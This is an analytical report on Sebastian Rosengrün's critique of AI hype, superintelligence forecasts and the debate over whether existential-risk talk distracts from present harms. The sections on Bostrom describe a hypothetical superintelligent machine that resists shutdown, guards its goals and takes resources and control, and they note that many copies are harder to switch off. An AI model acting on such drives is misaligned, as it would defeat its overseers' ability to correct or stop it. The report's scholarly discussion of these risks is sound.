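# Sebastian Rosengrün's critique of AI hype, superintelligence and existential-risk narratives

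## Rosengrün's work and the claims about superintelligence it answers

Sebastian Rosengrün is a philosopher in Berlin who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and digital technology. He has criticised speaking of "an AI" as though it were a being that might have a mind or rights, and he regards statements about the consciousness of future, more general machines as speculation. His criticism bears on a wider dispute over superintelligence. Most writers use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Some authors expect such an intellect to cure ageing and end poverty, and others expect it to wipe out humanity.

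Rosengrün came to AI from logic and the philosophy of language. He took his doctorate at the University of Bamberg in 2018 with a thesis on Saul Kripke, the American philosopher who shaped the modern theory of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been). De Gruyter published it as *Kripkes Metaphysik möglicher Welten* (Krebs 2019), under his earlier surname. The book defends a deflationary view of possibility and necessity, which gives them as little metaphysical weight as it can. He had already reviewed the German edition of Kripke's 1973 Oxford lectures in *Kripke, Saul: Referenz und Existenz* (Krebs 2015). The lectures deal with names that refer to nothing, a problem he returns to in his work on AI.

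CODE's staff page, *Dr. Sebastian Rosengrün*, lists him as Senior Lecturer in Science, Technology and Society at CODE University of Applied Sciences in Berlin. He previously taught at Augsburg and Bamberg, and his habilitation project, the second thesis that qualifies German academics for a chair, was about the nature of AI. He also writes software and can train a neural network. Sessionize's speaker profile, *Dr. Sebastian Rosengrün*, places him at a Berlin university, presumably CODE, from 2017 to 2024 and describes him as an AI strategist who advises businesses. The organisers of his Berlin talk, Rosengrün (2025), *Celebrating human qualities in the age of AI*, call him a consultant committed to digital humanism, the view that technology should serve human authorship and responsibility and that machines should not count as persons.

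Rosengrün's two main texts on AI, both from 2021, are an introductory book, *Künstliche Intelligenz zur Einführung* (Junius, Hamburg), and an essay on four puzzles in the philosophy of AI, "Was ist KI und wenn ja, wie viele?" ("What is AI, and if so, how many?"). The essay appears in the collection by Rathmann and Voigt (2021), *Natürliche und Künstliche Intelligenz im Anthropozän*. It is open access and was the only text of his available for this report, so the arguments attributed to him come from it. Judging by cross-references in the collection, the book appears to cover the history and vocabulary of AI in chapter 1, the philosophy of mind in chapter 2, superintelligence in section 3.2, and the ethics of creating artificial consciousness in section 4.5. Both texts predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and therefore most of what the public now understands by AI.

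The only futurist the essay discusses by name is the physicist Max Tegmark. It does not mention Bostrom or the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the two best-known writers on superintelligence. But Thomas Heichele, a philosopher of technology at Augsburg who also wrote for Rathmann and Voigt, cites section 3.2 of Rosengrün's book as an overview of the superintelligence idea among transhumanists. Rosengrün is therefore probably answering Kurzweil and Bostrom, though this is an inference.

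Making sense of their claims requires keeping two distinctions separate. John Searle, an American philosopher of mind, distinguished strong AI, a machine that really has a mind, from weak AI, which only performs as if it had one. The second distinction is between specialised AI, which does one kind of task, such as recognising images or planning routes, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Heichele points out that a machine might match people at everything and still experience nothing, so AGI need not be strong AI. Most arguments about superintelligence require only that a machine can perform this broad range of tasks, not that it has a mind in Searle's sense.

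### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The word "singularity" came into this debate from mathematics and physics. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, traces it to a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled in 1958. Von Neumann had said that technical progress seemed to be speeding up towards a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In 1983 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word to machine intelligence. He wrote that once people build intelligences greater than their own, the future becomes as opaque as the centre of a black hole. Ten years later he told a NASA symposium that the means to build them would exist within thirty years. The singularity now usually means the point at which technical change, driven by machine intelligence,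 becomes too fast for people to follow or foresee.

Kurzweil gave dates for this and plotted curves to support them. His argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in a 2001 essay and at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Technology, he holds, speeds up its own development, because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's and each stage shortens the work of the next. Any single technique eventually reaches its limits and stops improving much, but by then, on his account, pressure has built up for a successor, and overall progress continues. For computing he counts five such techniques: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plots the calculations per second that a fixed sum of money bought under each, and the line keeps rising from one technique to the next.

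The argument's force comes from how fast repeated doubling increases a quantity. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a thousandfold gain takes twenty years and a millionfold gain takes forty. Someone who extends the first few doublings in a straight line will eventually underestimate the growth by a factor of thousands.

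Kurzweil adds that the doubling time shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings then take about thirteen years, and the next ten take about four and a half. He claims that growth becomes so steep that anyone living through it would see a break in history, but not that it ever becomes infinite.

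Kurzweil derives two dates from these curves. He predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test by holding a conversation that judges cannot tell from a person's, which he takes as the mark of human-level intelligence. He thinks this will require software as well as hardware, and he expects the software to come largely from studying how the brain works. He places the singularity in 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence produced in that one year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), but his earlier predictions were different. As Krüger recounts, Kurzweil's first book, in 1990, put the arrival of a conscious computer between 2020 and 2070, and his 1999 book had humans and machines merging by 2099.

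### From Good's explosion to Bostrom's catastrophe

Bostrom's argument starts from a 1965 article by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was still hopeful, and opened the article by saying that human survival depended on building one early.

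Good's argument requires only a machine that has become better than people at one particular job. It does not depend on a trend like the one Kurzweil extrapolates, which human engineers have kept going for a century.

In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom asks how fast such an explosion would go, and answers with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. While people do all the work, optimisation power grows only as fast as they add staff and money. Once the system does most of the work on itself, each gain in its intelligence also increases optimisation power.

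If the system's design effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance, the denominator, stays constant, then the growth rate is also proportional to I, so I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and I grows linearly, with no explosion. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably be low around the human level, partly because a system could gain a lot by running on more hardware or reading what people have already written. He therefore expected that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive, lasting anywhere from minutes to a few years.

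The argument so far gives no cause for alarm, since a very fast rise in intelligence might be very good news if greater intelligence brought greater wisdom. Bostrom denies that it must in his orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and argues that more or less any level of it can be combined with more or less any final goal. His well-known example is a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is only about what is possible, so on its own it gives no reason to expect a machine with bad goals.

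Much of the rest of the argument comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims will usually help an agent, whatever its final goal. These aims are to continue existing, keep its goals unchanged, become more capable and control more resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008. A paperclip machine could resist being switched off without hating anyone, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. It also has uses for the matter and energy that people depend on.

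Bostrom concludes from these steps that a superintelligent machine could cause an existential catastrophe. He uses the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A machine that pulled ahead quickly enough could gain a decisive lead over everybody else. Its goals might not include human welfare unless somebody managed to include it, and nearly any other goal would give the machine reasons to take control. None of these steps requires the machine to be conscious.

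*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticises the existential-risk argument as a whole, and reduces it to a chain in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. Misalignment means that a machine's goals differ from what people want. El Louadi finds the same chain in two publications from 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described superhuman AI arriving within about two years. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued that such AI would kill everyone. El Louadi also argues that focusing on existential risk takes attention and resources away from harms that AI does now, which this report calls the distraction argument.

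### Shared premise, separate claims

The hopeful and the fearful versions came from the same circle. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. It was first organised as a movement in California, and in 1998 Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association. According to Krüger's *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* (2019), he coordinated or chaired it until 2008. Yudkowsky's views changed more. In 1999 he wrote principles for "Singularitarians", who were to work towards superhuman intelligence as the way to something like utopia, and he went on to co-found the institute that later became a centre of warnings about it. Kurzweil joined this circle late. When Krüger attended a transhumanist congress in London in 2000, nobody he met there had heard of Kurzweil.

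The two positions are easy to conflate because they have common origins, and critics often do so. Both sides hold that machines far more intelligent than people are possible and may come fairly soon. Kurzweil adds that people will merge with these machines and share their powers. Bostrom adds orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and reaches the opposite forecast. Neither addition follows from the shared premise. Someone could accept that superintelligence is coming and reject both, for instance because they expect it to remain a tool under ordinary control.

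A transhumanist may want drugs against ageing or better prostheses and still think superintelligence is a fantasy. For this reason, Krüger separates transhumanists, who want to improve human beings, from what he calls technological posthumanists, who believe machines will carry evolution forward in our place. He counts Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec among the posthumanists. A criticism of one of these claims may not apply to the others. An argument that AGI is impossible would, if it worked, undercut both Kurzweil and Bostrom, but an argument that uploading a mind to a computer would not preserve the person would not address Bostrom's fear.

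### Booms and winters

Researchers have made confident forecasts about AI since the field began. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon named the field in their proposal for a two-month workshop held at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Heichele notes that the participants were aiming for general intelligence, whereas most later research went into specialised systems. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had attended the workshop, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

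In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for it collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill harshly criticised AI in a report to Britain's research council, which led to similar cuts there. Historians usually date the first "AI winter", a period of lost confidence and scarce funding, from about 1974 to 1980. A second boom followed, based on expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules gathered from human specialists. Japan began its ambitious Fifth Generation computer project in 1982. In 1987 the market for the specialised machines that ran many expert systems collapsed, and the second winter lasted until roughly 1993.

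The present AI boom goes back to 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and it reached the general public with ChatGPT. People often describe such episodes as a hype cycle, in which inflated expectations about a technology are followed by disappointment. The research firm Gartner draws the cycle as a curve with a "peak of inflated expectations" and then a trough, and it placed generative AI, which produces text and images, at the peak. According to the curve, disillusionment should have come next, but the German digital industry association BVDW reported in its *KI Playbook* (2024) that both the hype and the technical progress had continued.

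## Rosengrün's argument about the term AI, hype and superintelligence

Rosengrün doubts that the word "AI" refers to any particular thing, although every forecast about superintelligence assumes that such a thing exists or will exist. *What Is AI, and If So, How Many?* (Rosengrün, 2023), the English version of his essay, begins by comparing the sentence "This AI has mental states" with "The present king of France has a bald head". Bertrand Russell made the bald king famous in 1905, when he asked how to treat a statement whose subject does not exist. The problem with the sentence is that France is a republic and has no king, so a better definition of baldness would not help. Rosengrün thinks that philosophers of AI have argued since the 1950s about what thinking and feeling are, but have mostly neglected to say which object would be doing the thinking.

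Rosengrün first distinguishes two meanings of the term AI. It can mean research that models natural intelligence in order to understand it, sometimes with biochemistry instead of computers. In that sense, he says, nothing that exists today is an AI, because simulating intelligence doesn't produce intelligence, just as an hour in a flight simulator doesn't produce a flight. AI can also be a loose name for a group of software engineering techniques: machine learning with neural networks, language processing, machine vision, automated reasoning and planning. His four puzzles concern AI in this second sense.

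### Every computer or none

In Rosengrün's first puzzle, rule-based systems, such as a list of if-then instructions, either are AI or are not. Every technique commonly called AI reduces completely to a rule-based system, however complex, and so does every other computer program. If rule-based systems are AI, every program is AI, and if they are not, no program is. Either way, the term "AI" does not distinguish a special class of machines.

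The argument fails as a proof because its first premise leaves out the possibility that some rule-based systems are AI and others are not. Every melody consists of notes, but that doesn't mean every string of notes is a melody, or that none is. Someone could distinguish AI from other rule-based systems by complexity, by what the program can do, or by whether it learned from data.

Rosengrün partly concedes this. He says computer scientists can work with a loose term, and it makes no difference to them whether a neural network differs from a program that prints "Hello World" in kind or only in complexity. He objects to the claim that a machine has a mind *because* it is an AI. If that were the reason, he replies, his smartphone and an old Commodore 64 would have minds too. His argument establishes less than the paradox suggests, but it soundly shows that anyone who believes a particular machine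 has a mind needs to name the feature responsible, rather than rely on the label "AI".

For Rosengrün, the claim that every computer is an AI and has mental states is less silly than it sounds. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam once defended functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. As Rosengrün presents it, any machine that can run any program would then work on the same principle as a human mind. But the criterion for AI would then be the ability to run any program, and "AI" would only be an unfortunate name for programming, with science-fiction connotations that invite "magical associations".

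If no computer is an AI, then "this AI" is an empty name, like the king's title or a name from fiction. People can say that unicorns have pink manes without supposing that unicorns exist. Rosengrün allows that "artificial intelligence" might one day refer to something that does not reduce to rules, but he thinks this would probably reflect a change in how people use the words more than a change in technology. He recommends talking about specific techniques instead.

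### Robots and Theseus's computer

The second puzzle concerns robots, which people easily picture as artificial persons. Rosengrün argues that most robots that seem intelligent are more like printers, because a server controls them over a network. The processor inside the robot mainly passes data along, while a data centre does the heavy computation needed to recognise objects or speech. The same server usually runs many robots and hands some of the work to other programs. So even if the computer had a mind, the robot would not. Rosengrün writes that when somebody breaks his little finger, he is the one who feels it and suffers an injustice, not the finger. If anything could feel when a robot is damaged, it would have to be the whole system, and nobody has said where that system ends. He thinks this becomes a practical problem once governments grant rights to robots, as Saudi Arabia did to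 the humanoid robot Sophia.

This puzzle depends on how engineers build robots. Onboard computers do most of the perception and steering in driverless cars, and the puzzle would not apply to a robot that ran all its software on board. The other two puzzles still would, because they are about computers in general.

In the ancient paradox, the Athenians replace the planks of Theseus's ship one by one, and philosophers ask whether it is still the same ship. Rosengrün's Theseus is a teenager who has written an AI called Minotaur that finds its way out of mazes. His friend Ariadne replaces his computer's graphics card, hard drive and motherboard, and copies all his data to the new drive. She then puts the old parts into her own computer and starts the Minotaur that is still on the old drive. The puzzle is which of the two Minotaurs is the original.

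Rosengrün first considers the hardware. A better webcam would change what the Minotaur "sees", much as stronger glasses change what a person sees without making them a different person. But someone can replace a computer's central parts just as easily, and computer scientists disagree about which parts those are. Some count only the processor, while others include the memory, the motherboard or the hard disk. Rosengrün admits that this adds little to the ancient paradox.

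The fourth puzzle, about software, is more original. If the Minotaur is its source code, it is a text document, and hardly anyone thinks that text documents have feelings. Operating systems and backups also constantly make exact copies of it, so no one can tell which copy is the real one. If the Minotaur instead exists only while the program runs, Theseus creates a conscious individual whenever he starts the program and kills it whenever he quits. Someone might reply that quitting only puts the Minotaur into a kind of coma, but Rosengrün answers that Theseus should then ask before waking it. And when Theseus changes a line of code and recompiles the program, he overwrites the old version entirely, which would amount to murder. All software engineering would then be immoral. Rosengrün calls this conclusion absurd but thinks it follows directly from the claim that an AI has mental states.

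That last step goes too far. Even if one program had a mind, a spreadsheet need not have one unless the all-or-nothing premise of the first puzzle were true. Not everyone finds the more modest conclusion absurd. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind whom Rosengrün cites, argues that the first conscious machines would probably suffer from their engineers' mistakes, and he has called for a worldwide moratorium on research that aims to create them. Rosengrün acknowledges that his puzzle does not refute functionalism. He objects that some people are inconsistent when they say in public that AI can have a mind, because they are also enthusiastic about building more of it and seldom mention what this would mean for the programs they delete.

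### From the puzzles to AGI and the singularity

The essay discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI) only in its last paragraphs. Rosengrün puts the burden of proof on whoever ascribes something to an AI, since they must explain what the ascription is about. He argues that the burden is heavier with AGI because none exists and it is questionable whether anyone can build one. A claim that AGI would be conscious is therefore like a claim about unicorns. He notes that even Max Tegmark, who speculates at length about the consciousness of such machines, concedes that there is no guarantee people will ever build them. In the German version, which Rathmann and Voigt published, a footnote restricts the point to AGI made from ordinary software and leaves aside anything grown by genetic or biochemical means.

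The comparison with unicorns is weaker than it looks. Saul Kripke, on whom Rosengrün relies here, thought that unicorn stories leave open what sort of animal a unicorn would be, so no discovery could show that unicorns had existed all along. "AGI", however, is shorthand for a description, and anyone can check whether a given machine fits it. Nothing fitted the description "powered aeroplane" in 1900, but engineers could already say sensible things about how much lift one would need. The fact that AGI does not exist is therefore a poor reason to dismiss claims about what it could do, though it is a good reason for caution about its inner life, for which nobody has a settled test.

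The essay never uses the word "hype". The fullest source for Rosengrün's views on hype is *Sebastian*, an episode of the podcast Product Pioneers. It was apparently recorded in April 2023, since the guest says that GPT-4 came out the month before. The episode gives only the guest's first name, but he is almost certainly Rosengrün, because he teaches in the same programme at CODE, wrote his doctorate on modal logic and had published a book on AI.

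Assuming he is the speaker, Rosengrün declined to call ChatGPT a revolution. He said the public's reaction might have been one, but the mathematics behind neural networks was decades old, and the newer models had mostly gained size and training data. He compared them to model aeroplanes that grow more accurate and perhaps fly a little higher but remain models. People who see a mind in a chatbot reminded him of a baby who looks into a mirror without recognising itself. He also told the story of ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by asking stock questions, and people confided in it, to Weizenbaum's dismay. This kind of hype comes from the audience as much as from the companies, since people treat a program that answers them in sentences as a person.

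He was blunter about the singularity, which he listed among "wild speculations", giving the date 2045. The automatic transcript garbles the name of the person who predicted it, but the date is Ray Kurzweil's. Rosengrün put turning people into cyborgs or transhumans in the same category, and said that philosophers should be careful about forecasts because people had so often been wrong. He preferred to discuss the social problems that AI was already causing. He was expressing a general distrust of long-range prediction, not arguing against Kurzweil's curves. Yet in the same conversation he made a forecast of his own, that computers would never have emotions or consciousness, which goes further than anything in the essay.

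The podcast ends with Rosengrün's advice to ask how magical a human being is instead of how magical AI is. Two years later he returned to this theme in the TEDx talk. According to the organisers' description, he recounted his path from coding to philosophy and back, and invited the audience to look past the hype and see intelligence, creativity and love as what is truly magical in human life. This is a view about what people should value, and a transhumanist who wants more years of love and creative work could share it.

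None of these texts discusses Nick Bostrom, so what Rosengrün's account implies for him, and for much of Kurzweil's work, must be inferred. "The superintelligence" has the same grammar as "this AI", so Rosengrün would presumably ask what it refers to: a file of learned parameters, one running copy, all the copies together, or the data centre along with the company that operates it. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, and some in his circle hope to survive as software. The fourth puzzle raises a problem for that hope. If a mind were a program, it could run in a thousand exact copies, and nothing in the program would determine which copy was the original person.

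### A machine that understands nothing

Bostrom can accept nearly all of Rosengrün's argument and keep his own conclusion, because he defines superintelligence by performance, not by understanding or feeling. The publisher's description of *Superintelligenz*, the German edition of his book, compares humans beside such a machine to gorillas, whose future now depends on people. The danger to gorillas comes from what people can do, whether or not people have an inner life.

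Most of the puzzles don't weaken this argument. The WannaCry worm disrupted English hospitals in 2017, and the damage was real regardless of which copy was the original. The facts behind the puzzles can even make Bostrom's worry more serious. A program with thousands of identical copies is harder to switch off than one that runs on a single computer, and a server that controls many robots can do more than a single robot can.

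The analogy with flight simulators also fails here. A simulated flight takes nobody anywhere, but a simulated calculation gives the right sum, and a simulated proof is a proof if every step is valid. Whether a simulation is good enough depends on what people need from it. A good imitation of a mind may well not be enough for company or moral standing, but only the result matters when the task is to design a weapon or a better computer chip.

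Some of Rosengrün's points still hold, including his objection to careless talk of conscious machines, though it applies more to Kurzweil, who has predicted them, than to Bostrom. His question about reference also has some force against Bostrom's account of goals. Bostrom argues that a machine would protect itself and its goal, so it matters which system has the goal. A model that answers thousands of users in separate sessions, and that its developer replaces every few months, is not obviously one agent with one set of aims. Bostrom could answer that copies with the same goal would work towards the same end whether or not anyone counts them as one individual. That reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence that real systems have stable goals, which the definition of superintelligence does not provide.

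On the question of responsibility, Rosengrün said in the podcast that it is a misconception to call an AI racist, because people produced the language it learned from. This may not settle every case, since a system may behave in ways that nobody specified or wanted. But asking which people and machines are behind "the AI" is useful to anyone who worries about losing control of it, because they would need to know what to switch off.

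### Results since the podcast

Rosengrün's one claim about capabilities that later events could test is that a computer cannot, by definition, come up with anything original, because its circuits determine everything it does. He made this claim in the Product Pioneers conversation and credited the thought to Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician. He accepted that the output might surprise a user, as a monkey at a typewriter might, but saw little hope that generative AI could replace cutting-edge research.

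In December 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a system called FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A language model generates short programs, an automatic checker scores them, and the best ones go back to the model to build on. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of grid points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a set of 512 points; the largest previously known had 496. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025) Google DeepMind described a successor that found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

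These results already count against the forecast about research, although people chose the problems and wrote the programs that checked the answers. They don't count against the definition, because no evidence could. If a set of points larger than any that mathematicians had found is unoriginal merely because a computer produced it, then "original" describes the maker rather than the work. The results also weaken the mirror comparison, since the models helped to find constructions that were not in the texts they learned from. If Rosengrün was right that nothing in ChatGPT's basic design was new, then the age of a design is a bad guide to what engineers can achieve by enlarging and refining it.

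The intelligence explosion has also become harder to dismiss as pure speculation. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and it sped up a calculation used to train them, cutting their training time by 1%. This is a partial version of the loop that I. J. Good described in 1965, with people still involved. In Bostrom's terms, the systems now supply some of the optimisation power that improves them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the wider trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and used those times to estimate how long a task could be before a model failed at it half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend does not prove that an explosion is under way, since people with growing budgets could produce it without help from AI, and it does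 not directly support Kurzweil's date of 2045. But researchers can now measure part of the process, so critics who still call it speculation need to explain what is wrong with the measurement.

The evidence is much weaker for claims that superintelligence has already arrived. When METR required a model to succeed four times out of five instead of half the time, the tasks it could manage were only about a fifth as long. This result fits Rosengrün's warning about people who treat a chatbot's answers as authoritative. A model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when someone rewords it, and a user who asks only once has no way of noticing.

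## Whether long-term risk distracts from present harms

In his essay on the four puzzles, Rosengrün does not argue that fear of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now. He complains instead that it is "misleading" to ask whether an AI can think or have rights. In the podcast, the speaker who is almost certainly Rosengrün came closer to the distraction argument when he said that he preferred to discuss the social problems AI was already causing. But this preference does not show that he believes another subject draws attention away from those problems.

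The practical problems he mentions in the essay come from treating machines as persons. These include Saudi Arabia's robot citizen, people who may fall in love with robots, and the European Parliament's idea of "electronic persons". In 2017 the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this legal status for the most advanced robots, which would make them responsible for damage they cause. Rosengrün objects that an individual can hold rights only if it is clear what that individual is and which parts belong to it. Someone could turn this into a distraction argument, since a court looking for a guilty robot may overlook the company that built it. But that is a reconstruction, and it concerns robot personhood rather than extinction.

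Rosengrün's interest in present harms shows in the present-tense title of his 2022 *Digital Society* article, *Why AI is a Threat to the Rule of Law*. The title doesn't indicate whether he thinks fear of extinction makes that threat worse.

Rosengrün makes no claim about attention in the essay, so findings on where attention goes neither support nor refute his argument there. Whether talk of conscious machines is confused does not depend on how much press coverage it takes from other topics.

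### The argument in premises

Other critics do make the distraction argument. Melanie Mitchell, an American computer scientist, told the newspaper *El País* in April 2024 that concentrating on existential threats only takes the focus away from things that are important now. An editorial in *Nature* had made a similar case in 2023. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected statements like these and built one argument from them, without attributing the whole of it to anybody:

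1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment; technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy and argue for regulating themselves; AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks; and politicians concentrate their bills on AI that may exist one day.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.
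3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues judge them "largely unsupported". They released this analysis as a preprint and then published it in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2026. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

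Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. Their best objection is that the release of ChatGPT explains both, so the fear need not have attracted the money.

The preprint is less convincing about politicians. It cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, as evidence that governments still attended to present harms. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month the preprint came out. The preprint also concedes that some distraction is possible. Someone worried about bias may want developers to focus on cleaning the training data, which someone worried about losing control of AI may consider useless.

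The reconstruction has a weakness, because it puts four effects into one premise when a critic needs only one of them. It also leaves out the simplest version of the argument, that people have limited attention. Critics claim that attention is scarce, that companies gain from talk of extinction, and that such talk steers policy towards the wrong problems. These three claims need different evidence.

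### Scarce attention

The best evidence on whether talk of long-term risk distracts people from present harms comes from three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants in every group worried more about the immediate harms than about extinction.

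The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes's announcement of the results, in which she called extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom". She was not trying to vindicate the people who warn of them. She also described the findings cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing people's alertness to present problems.

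That caution is right, because the experiments measured what people felt after reading a few headlines. A participant can easily worry about two things at once, while a newspaper has limited front-page space and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days. Hoes and Gilardi refute the claim that fear of extinction displaces people's other worries, but they did not measure how editors, foundations or parliaments divide their time and money.

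Whether institutions must trade attention to present harms against attention to long-term risk depends on whether their total attention is fixed. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains this using AI ethics, which he defines as work on present concerns such as bias, privacy and deepfakes, and AI safety, which he defines as work on preventing a takeover by machines. Suppose each field gets 50 units of attention. If the total stays at 100 and safety gains 20, ethics drops to 30. But if alarm about safety makes people more interested in AI's effects generally and the total rises to 140, each field can gain 20.

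Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, says that only evidence can decide between these possibilities. Several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics rose substantially during 2023, after two open letters had put extinction in the headlines. This does not prove that the letters helped, since ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything about AI. Swoboda and colleagues rely on the same figures, so their paper is not independent confirmation. Häggström also cites an experiment by Friedrich (2023), who found that people who had first read about AI safety were more supportive of addressing problems in AI ethics. That goes further than the Zurich result, since it suggests that concern about safety can strengthen concern about ethics.

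Talk of extinction may also hold attention less well than its critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public more involved in governing AI, argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

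### What companies gain

The second claim is about the motives of those who warn about AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, has pointed out that some of them also invest heavily in it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use existential risk to present themselves as responsible, which takes pressure off them to repair the damage they already do. Talk of extinction can also make a product seem more impressive by implying that it is very powerful.

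Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy companies historically played down the dangers of their products, and that exaggerating them would invite regulation. This is a fair point about industry in general, but AI companies might welcome rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. Swoboda and colleagues also mention a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's agreements stopped staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. They take this as a sign that OpenAI would rather restrict discussion of every harm than use extinction as a distraction. But a company could speak freely about distant dangers while keeping its employees quiet about current ones.

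Companies can gain from the distraction argument as well as from warnings of extinction, which is a difficulty for the critics. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was developing large models at the time, and strict rules against catastrophic risks could have slowed it down. Such motives are a reason to check what executives say and to keep them from writing the rules alone, but not evidence of whether the danger is real.

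### Laws for the wrong problems

The claim about policy is the most serious of the three, because a misdirected law can leave people without protection for years. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that stories of catastrophic AI already affect who has power and what governments decide. They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 publications on AI and existential risk, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each remaining paper.

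Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the 81 papers considered what a runaway AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and political support. Authors tended to treat growing capability as a given, and many put a number on the probability of disaster with little basis. Bareis and colleagues recommend studying how AI is embedded in society now, because any future AI will develop from those conditions. This recommendation is the strongest part of their paper, and people who take existential risk seriously could accept it, since anyone who fears losing control of AI has reason to ask who owns the data centres.

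Bareis and colleagues rely on examples for effects on policy, which a review of academic papers can't measure. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety, which had issued that warning, helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and colleagues also argue that Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, and the ties of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance, helped make existential risk central to American policy.

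The American examples don't support the claim well. Andreessen thinks the real danger is that regulation will slow AI down, and Häggström counts him among the "accelerationists", who oppose both AI safety and AI ethics. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, in September 2024, partly because it overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models. The same month he signed several laws against deepfakes. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on catastrophic risks, and within weeks a law on companion chatbots, which followed reports of teenagers' suicides. California's legislators evidently had time to address both catastrophic risks and present harms, but one state's example cannot settle whether the first distracts from the second.

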